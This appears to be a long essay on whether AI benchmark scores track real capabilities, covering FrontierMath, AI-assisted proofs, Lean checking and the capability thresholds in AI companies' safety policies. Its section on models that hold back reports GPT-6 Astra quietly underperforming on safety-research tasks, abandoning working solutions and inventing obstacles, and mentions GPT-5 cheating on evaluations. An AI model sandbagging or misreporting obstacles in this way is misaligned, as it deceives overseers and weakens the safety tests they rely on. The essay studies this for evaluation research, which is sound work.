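OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement in October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 whatever the panel decided, but OpenAI would have to share revenue only until the panel confirmed AGI. The announcement didn't say what test the experts would use. They would have had to choose between a standard like Hendrycks and colleagues', based on an educated adult, and one like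 Marcus's, based on prizewinners, and a great deal of money would have depended on their choice.

Huxiu reported that by September 2026 a fixed term had replaced the AGI trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally announcing that OpenAI had achieved AGI, he replied that AGI no longer had any connection with the agreement and was now more of a mission or a spiritual concept. Under the 2025 terms, a formal announcement would have sent the question to the expert panel.

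## Mathematics benchmarks and the proofs that followed

RoBERTa's high score on Winograd schemas in 2019 was a poor guide to what else it could do. Mathematics scores have been a better guide. As AI systems learned to solve the problems on a very hard private exam, they also began proving theorems that mathematicians had wanted to prove for decades. This is the clearest case so far of test scores predicting what AI would do outside the test.

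The research institute Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath exam in late 2024. More than 70 mathematicians worked on it, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of AI and mathematical reasoning. The problems were new, and Epoch AI kept them unpublished so that the answers wouldn't turn up in a model's training data.

Each problem has one definite answer, such as a very large number, so a program can mark it. The answers also have to be "guessproof", which rules out yes-or-no questions because a model could get half of them right by guessing. Models can run code and search the web during the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that searching is fair because the problems aren't public.

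Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate level to early research. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025, has 48 problems that should be hard even for specialists.

When a benchmark marks only the final answer, a model might get it right by working out some small cases by computer, finding a pattern and extrapolating, without being able to explain why the pattern holds. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises this worry about mathematics benchmarks in general, however hard their problems are.

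### Who had seen the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. When this became public, it cast doubt on the score OpenAI had reported for its o3 model. Epoch AI and OpenAI replied that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems.

A verbal agreement is weak protection, but Epoch AI also withheld some problems from OpenAI. If OpenAI had trained its models on the problems it could see, the models should do better on those than on the withheld ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives this comparison for one model, and the Tier 4 article gives the figures for an older one.

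| Model | Problems | Solved, OpenAI had the solution | Solved, solution withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5 Pro (best of two runs) | Tier 4 | 11% | 25% |

The check is weaker for Tiers 1 to 3, because OpenAI had all 290 questions and lacked only 53 of the solutions, which its staff could have tried to work out. On Tier 4, OpenAI lacked both the questions and the solutions for 20 problems, and both models did better on those than on the rest. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on withheld and shared problems, either on Tiers 1 to 3 or on Tier 4. So there is no sign that access inflated the Tier 4 scores, though with so few problems a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

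### From 5% to 97.6%

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved before. It also reported that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%. Because the tier was revised, the first and last figures aren't strictly comparable, but the revision could hardly explain such a large rise.

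Results on problems with no answer key are evidence that high scores on FrontierMath, unlike those on the Winograd schemas, showed the intended capability. A sceptic could have disputed this if the scores were the only evidence.

| Date in 2026 | Question | Answer | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Can the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow break down? | Yes, with an outside force | Internal OpenAI model |
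| 20 November | Can they break down without an outside force? | Yes | AI working with two mathematicians |
| 20 November | Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Yes | Anthropic's Claude, working with a mathematician |
| 4 December | Is the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture true? | No | Internal OpenAI model |

The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are both among the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a standard estimate. The Poincaré question is whether every space that matches the four-dimensional sphere when continuous stretching is allowed also matches it when every change has to be smooth. The conjecture was that it does, but OpenAI's model constructed a counterexample.

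Contamination can't explain these results, because no solution existed for a model to memorise. Unlike benchmark problems, open problems also come with no guarantee that they can be solved. Many claims about AI fail when extended from exam questions to research questions, but in this case the ability shown on exam questions carried over to research.

### How much the score predicted

Astra scored 97.6%, but none of the systems in the table is known to be Astra. An internal model stronger than Astra found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026) reports that the Poincaré result also came from an internal model. The Riemann proof came from a rival company's AI. OpenAI says Astra had also helped to solve long-standing open problems. The famous cases show that the best systems became capable of major proofs as the best scores rose, but not that a particular model's score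 predicts what that model will prove. A direct test would be to give models with different FrontierMath scores the same open problems and the same budget.

There was also little warning, since OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result five days after releasing Astra on 3 September. In a post on the day of the release, the mathematician Terence Tao described an AI solution to that problem as increasingly realistic (Tao, 2026). People who had watched the scores climb through 13% and 38% had more notice, but they couldn't have worked out from the scores which problem would be solved or when.

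The AI's share of the credit also varies. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge steered the work over several months, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one that might let him combine two ideas. By his account, Claude supplied a key step near the end. By contrast, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes in a digest of the news coverage that most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. FrontierMath is closer to the October results, since nobody steers the model during the test.

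### What a computer-checked proof adds

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In theory people could do this by hand, but there are so many steps that they use software such as Lean. FrontierMath's marking program checks only the final answer, whereas Lean rejects a proof if any step fails.

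Lean can still accept a proof of a statement that differs from the intended theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But zero is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean could then accept a trivial proof as a proof of a hard theorem.

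Buzzard recommends four checks on AI-generated code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem people care about?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that exact statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean itself?

These checks matter in practice. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

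The Riemann proof passed all four within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the proof's 17 million lines. Experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, before any proof existed. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Joachim Breitner wrote one of these checkers after people found a spate of bugs in Lean and similar checkers during 2026. But he writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless asked to.

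OpenAI gave two proofs on the Poincaré conjecture. The Lean code covers one of them, and a public build report records that Lean accepted its central theorem. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the code doesn't cover the papers' further claims, such as that infinitely many of these unusual spheres exist. The other proof uses tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to invent. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted but joked that without a Lean version "maybe it is nonsense!"

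One advantage of a benchmark over a proof is that it records failures. Astra's 97.6% means it missed about one problem in forty. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that the hypothesis is true and that some process found a proof, but the public doesn't know how many other famous problems the same systems tried and failed to solve. Estimating a system's reliability takes both kinds of evidence.

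### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that this use harms mathematics because solving such problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

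For generations, solving a famous problem was a good proxy for understanding, because people could rarely do it without finding new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will mass-produce true-or-false verdicts, often in a rush, without isolating the new ideas or crediting earlier work. In terms of Goodhart's law, solutions and understanding went together because both came from people thinking hard about a problem, and a system that reaches the solution another way can break that link.

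The Riemann proof, which came ten weeks later, fits this description well. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop" in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but can't yet explain why.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, pointed out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. On this view, mathematicians can build on a verified machine proof in the same way. That is a fair defence of using such proofs, but it leaves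 open where the next generation of ideas will come from.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that mathematics is about understanding and made a better case against the declaration. He argued that for decades universities and journals have rewarded people for producing results, so it is odd to blame machines for becoming good at producing them. He also questioned the assumption that AI could become extremely good at proving theorems without getting better at the rest of mathematics. The medallists' main concern is whether people will understand the results. Even if they are right to worry, it doesn't follow that the AI has no understanding.

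### What could show understanding

In *If math is more than proof* (2026), the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have long given it for a new proof. The same standard could apply to AI. Testers could give graduate students an AI's explanation of a proof and see whether the students can then prove a related result that the explanation doesn't mention. They could also change one assumption in a theorem and ask the model which step of the proof fails. Both tests would be much harder to mark than FrontierMath, which is probably one reason benchmarks of this kind are rarer.

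The evidence so far is mixed. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a readable proof about a simpler set of fluid equations, which three mathematicians wrote with heavy AI help. The Riemann proof came last. So AI can contribute to work that people can follow, at least when people do some of the writing.

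That same day a Stanford mathematician posted a 940-page proof, written without AI, of a broader form of the Riemann hypothesis. Another expert had been reading it for months. According to Torres, about eight hours after it was posted, several readers had used AI models to identify problems in it. FrontierMath doesn't test the ability to find a flaw in someone else's long argument, which is part of what people mean by understanding mathematics.

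FrontierMath was a good measure of the ability to solve hard, well-posed problems. The Riemann hypothesis and the Poincaré conjecture are also problems of this kind, because people had stated both precisely long before any AI worked on them. The benchmark never measured whether a model could choose a question worth asking, invent a concept that others would use, or explain a proof to someone else. Mathematicians need all three abilities, but a model could have scored 100% on Tier 4 without any of them.

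## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

AI companies use capability tests to decide how dangerous a model might be. A mistake in those tests could matter far more than one in FrontierMath, where overstating AI's mathematical ability would have embarrassed some people and done little other harm.

The leading companies publish policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. These policies name capabilities that would make a model much riskier, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon or doing AI research without people. Each capability has a threshold, and the company plans stronger precautions for any model that reaches it. Testers try to find out whether a new model has reached a threshold. If they conclude that it hasn't,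 the company keeps its current precautions.

### Why a missed capability is the costlier mistake

A company that wrongly concludes its model is below a threshold may release it, or use it internally, without the precautions its own policy requires. The opposite mistake, treating a harmless model as dangerous, wastes time and money. So safety testers care most about whether a low score means the model lacks the capability, whereas most disputes about Turing tests and ARC-AGI were about high scores.

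OpenAI had good reason to look for settings that raised its ARC-AGI-3 score, and it found them. The incentive is reversed in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score allows a company to ship its product. The company then has no commercial reason to check whether the harness was deleting the model's reasoning.

Weak elicitation can make a clean test result much less reliable. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, and a test detects it in 95 of them but wrongly flags 90 of the 900 harmless models. Of the 815 models with a clean result, 5 (about 0.6%) are dangerous. If weak elicitation causes the test to miss 60 of the dangerous models instead of 5, and it still wrongly flags 90 harmless ones, then 60 of the 870 models with a clean result (about 7%) are dangerous.

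### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If AI improves much faster than expected, other dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them, and staff could lose track of what their systems are doing.

In the March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, one threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one was a model that could dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. The version that took effect in July 2026 has a single threshold, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes. Anthropic meets it if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it finds that AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they otherwise would, or expects them to.

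Replacing the whole research staff is a much higher threshold than replacing one beginner, and critics could call the change moving the goalposts. But the pace criterion is closer to the actual danger, since progress could double in speed while people still did much of the work.

Under its rule about pace, Anthropic compares current progress both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it saw before AI helped much. For the rule to apply, automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

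Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on how much computing goes into training it and how efficient the training methods are. Suppose, for illustration, that each accounted for half of past growth. If computing keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.

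Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experimental computing power matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed, so tripling output would take nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it would take four to nine times as much at first, and perhaps ten times after several months, because researchers would use up the easy ideas sooner.

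By the same arithmetic, if AI doubled what researchers could do, methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would speed up by only about 20%. So a researcher can truthfully say that AI has doubled their output while the company is still far from the threshold.

### METR's time horizon

Anthropic first relied on task suites, which are sets of research tasks such as making training code run faster. The evidence in the company's February 2026 risk report included these suites, a staff survey and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models.

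Task suites quickly become saturated, meaning that models get nearly everything right. A company can then no longer use the suite to show that a model lacks the capability. In a thread that wunan shared on the forum LessWrong, a reader of one Anthropic system card (the document a company publishes about a new model's tests) pointed out that all the research tests were close to saturation.

METR's own measure is meant to avoid this by placing tasks on a scale of difficulty. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks and found that the time they took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model can keep running.

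To find the horizon, METR runs a model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards 0% as tasks get longer:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β is the slope, which controls how much P falls each time t doubles.

For example, a model with a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling would have about a 23% chance of completing a four-hour task. The task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2).

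| Human time for the task | Chance of success (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The same model would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes. That figure is useful to an employer who wants dependable work, but a safety tester has more reason to look at the long tasks, because a model that succeeds at an eight-hour job one time in seven might try it seven times.

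### Too few long tasks

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers behind the measure, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. At that pace, going from 5.3 to 66 hours would take about two years, so the test could hardly distinguish the model from a model two years ahead of it.

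Cotra, who works at METR, gives three reasons. The suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, METR often had to guess how long people would take to complete the very long ones, and the suite was nearly saturated, so it couldn't measure how much harder a task the models could complete.

Saturation matters more for safety policies than for product announcements, because a company needs an upper limit on a model's horizon to conclude that the model is below a threshold. A nearly saturated suite can still show that the horizon is at least five hours, but it is worst at providing an upper limit.

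Models have kept improving since then. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Code that passes its tests

Time horizons can also overstate what a model can do, because a program usually grades the work. In a 2025 METR experiment on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use because of problems such as missing tests and poor formatting. A March 2026 METR study found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a popular benchmark.

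These experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may write tidier code. Some of the faults would matter less to a company using AI for its own research, since an experiment can run well on ugly code. But the results show that automatic marking can miss faults that a working programmer would notice.

Recent gains may also be less general than they look. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can train models by trial and error in these fields because a computer can easily check the answers. But a large part of research is choosing which experiment to run, and no program can grade that choice right away.

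For a safety policy, overestimating a model's capability is less harmful than underestimating it. But a company that gets used to dismissing high scores as hype may keep doing so after the scores become accurate.

### What staff say about their own speed

Companies can also ask researchers whether AI is speeding up their work. The system card in the thread that wunan shared reported a median productivity gain of 2 times among heavy users and a mean of over 3 times. The thread's writer suspected that these figures were inflated.

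A trial that METR ran in 2025 supports that suspicion. Experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

The answers also depend on what people are asked to estimate. In a METR (2026) survey, AI users reported that AI made their work a median of 3 times faster but only 1.4 to 2 times more valuable. Presumably, nobody would have bothered to do much of the extra work without AI.

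In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its claim that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

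METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of any public reports of automation supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A similarly bad measurement might lead a company to the wrong conclusion about its next model.

Productivity can be estimated from output instead of people's opinions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' productivity, though Kwa (2026) stressed that some colleagues disagreed. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is a strong assumption about AI-written code.

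### Estimates of the pace itself

None of this directly measures what the threshold is about, so Anthropic uses AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, for that. AECI combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. If the line through successive models' scores gets steeper, progress on the index has sped up.

In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". By August, Anthropic described its models as a key factor in the faster pace, although it still estimated the speed-up at less than a factor of 2.

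The estimates kept rising during the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites estimates of at least 1.5 times from the Claude Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 times from the system card for a Claude Haiku model. METR then got 1.9 times by adding newer internal models.

That last figure came from an unusually close inspection. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. METR takes no payment for such work, but Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that companies give it access and free use of their models.

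According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

| Estimate of the speed-up | Factor |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 |
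| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Same method, models from all developers | 1.4 |

The measurement is too imprecise to show whether Anthropic's factor is above or below the threshold of 2. If the uncertainty around the estimate of 1.9 roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true factor is above 2.

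METR offered two explanations for why the figure for all developers was lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Saying that progress is twice as fast also requires a scale on which each point stands for the same amount of improvement, just as each degree on a thermometer stands for the same change in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. If points near the top of AECI are easier to gain than points lower down, steady progress will look like acceleration, and if they are harder to gain, real acceleration may not show up.

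METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is less than a doubling, but Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

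### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster.

That is a reasonable motive, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk from it. But the redacted material included estimates of how fast methods were improving, details of the bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. According to Cotra, it also included METR's reasons for thinking that AI was behind most of the speed-up.

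Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no other change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included, and the company decides who can see them.

Bot Mutiny also lists some limits on METR's independence. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

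Anthropic's August risk report shows how much wording can matter. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

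METR calculated that one of the private report's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. That is just under 2, so the public statement was technically accurate. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the line, but a reader of the public version could not have known how close it was.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic announced its decision on the threshold in the paperwork for its planned sale of shares to the public. Zinner compared successive versions of the company's prospectus.

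- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. It also wrote that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It had not based this on what it had observed from current models.

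The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the declaration, gives Anthropic's view that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

A company has good reason to act on a forecast. A benchmark can show faster progress only after researchers have trained the better models, so a company that waits for proof will always take its precautions late. Declaring the threshold met too early is also a less serious mistake than missing a capability.

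The drawback is that a forecast is much harder to check than a test score. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A company could use an equally private forecast to decide that it had not met a threshold. Publishing even one number, such as the AECI score it expects by next June, would let outsiders later check how accurate its forecast was.

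Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, the company plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans more security research, regular alignment assessments and further risk reports with outside review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On 10 November the company was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision.

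### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's August report also covered misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue goals its makers didn't intend. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this as low. METR reviewed the claim in October 2026, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

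If an AI model isn't capable of causing a particular harm, that is a good reason not to worry that it will. But this reason will stop applying at some point as models become more capable, so companies have to keep testing them.

METR had little confidence in the other protections. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than public evidence suggested.

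The conclusion that risk was low depended mostly on the capability tests being right. If there had also been good safeguards, an error in the tests might not have mattered much. The tests were close to saturation, and capabilities were probably improving twice as fast as before, so an assessment of the models of July 2026 offers little reassurance about those of 2027.

### Models that hold back

Better prompts, better tools and more attempts bring out a model's best performance only if the model is trying. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes wasn't trying. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

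To measure the problem, OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks and changed the stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research on making AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

This is a validity problem, because the stated purpose changed Astra's score without changing what it could do. A tester who used only the safety version would have underestimated Astra's ability by more than a third. The higher score may also be too low, since it is only the better result from two descriptions.

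The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases, such as when the task was to teach models to evade monitoring. An open refusal is also easy for a tester to interpret, while a model that quietly does bad work looks just like one that can't do better.

Astra scored higher when the work was about making AI more capable, so this particular bias would not have hidden an ability to speed up AI research. The finding therefore doesn't show that Astra hid a dangerous capability. But another model might be biased against that work, or against anything to do with weapons, and it would then do worst on the tests that safety policies rely on most.

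METR had looked for deliberate underperformance before. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review suggested that GPT-5 was probably not holding back strategically, but it also caught many cases of cheating, which would have raised its scores. OpenAI also filled in a checklist, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

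That method works only if the signs appear where a reviewer can see them, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what Astra was doing. Matched tasks also help because they don't depend on reading the model's reasoning. But they can reveal only a gap in performance between the descriptions that testers think to compare, and a model that held back equally on both would show no gap. Testers can also train a copy of the model on similar tasks. A large jump in its score after very little training would suggest that the model already had the ability.

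Testers would have to repeat these checks for every new model, since Sol's clean result didn't predict Astra's gap. That gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

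## Which test designs kept tracking the capability

A model can also score below its capability by holding back. The table lists the main reasons a score may not match the capability in each of the eight cases. For the safety thresholds, "the result" means a finding that a model is below the threshold.

| Case | Intended construct | What testers scored | What else could produce the result | Later evidence |
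|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot contest, 2014 | Thinking | Judges' mistakes after five minutes | A persona, "unsure" verdicts | Eugene couldn't add two marbles to two |
| Three-party Turing tests | Intelligence (Turing) or humanlikeness (Jones and Bergen) | How often judges picked the machine as the human | Slang, typos, judges' stereotypes | Models also passed in fifteen-minute games, but GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA |
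| Kapor–Kurzweil wager | Human-level intelligence | Verdicts after two-hour interviews | Lenient judges, luck over a few trials | None yet |
| Winograd schemas | Common sense | Choices between two nouns | Word associations, leaked questions | Models solved some pairs from fragments |
| ARC-AGI | Efficiency at learning new tasks | Puzzles solved, later games and moves | Familiar formats, purpose-built software | o3 did badly on version 2, and Astra beat version 3 with its own memory features |
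| AGI claims of 2026 | The full range of human abilities | Nothing agreed | A convenient definition | People still disagree about the word |
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | Final answers to private problems | Patterns in small cases, access to the problems | AI proved famous theorems |
| Safety thresholds | Absence of a dangerous capability | Task suites, surveys, benchmark trends | Weak elicitation, a model holding back | METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was close to the threshold |

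Testers always had to score something narrower than what they wanted to know about. They usually scored it correctly, and most disputes were over what the score implied outside the test.

FrontierMath scores tracked the ability to solve hard, well-posed problems fairly closely, and results in the three-party games did the same for the ability to pass for a stranger in a short chat. People cared about both capabilities, and the task in each test was much like the task outside it. By contrast, choosing between two nouns, as Winograd schemas require, isn't useful in itself. The score mattered only as a sign of common sense, and a system could learn to score well without having it.

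Personas and word associations made machines look more capable than they were, while the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness made them look less capable. Safety decisions usually rely on low scores, so underestimating capability is the most serious error for them, and a test design that guards only against inflated scores does not prevent it.

### 445 benchmarks

These faults are common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used keywords and an AI screen to narrow 46,114 articles from six leading AI conferences to 522. Then 29 experts read those, kept the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

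| What the benchmark's article did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or gave uncertainty estimates | 16.0% |

Researchers dispute nearly half of the definitions, such as those of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 40% reused material from earlier benchmarks.

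Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the capability, keep other skills out of the score, choose representative questions, and acknowledge the limits of reused ones. They also recommend checking for contamination, using statistics to compare models, studying the models' errors, and explaining why the score measures the capability.

The advice about representative questions is easy to overlook. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle awkward numbers, which people writing an exam for humans have no reason to test.

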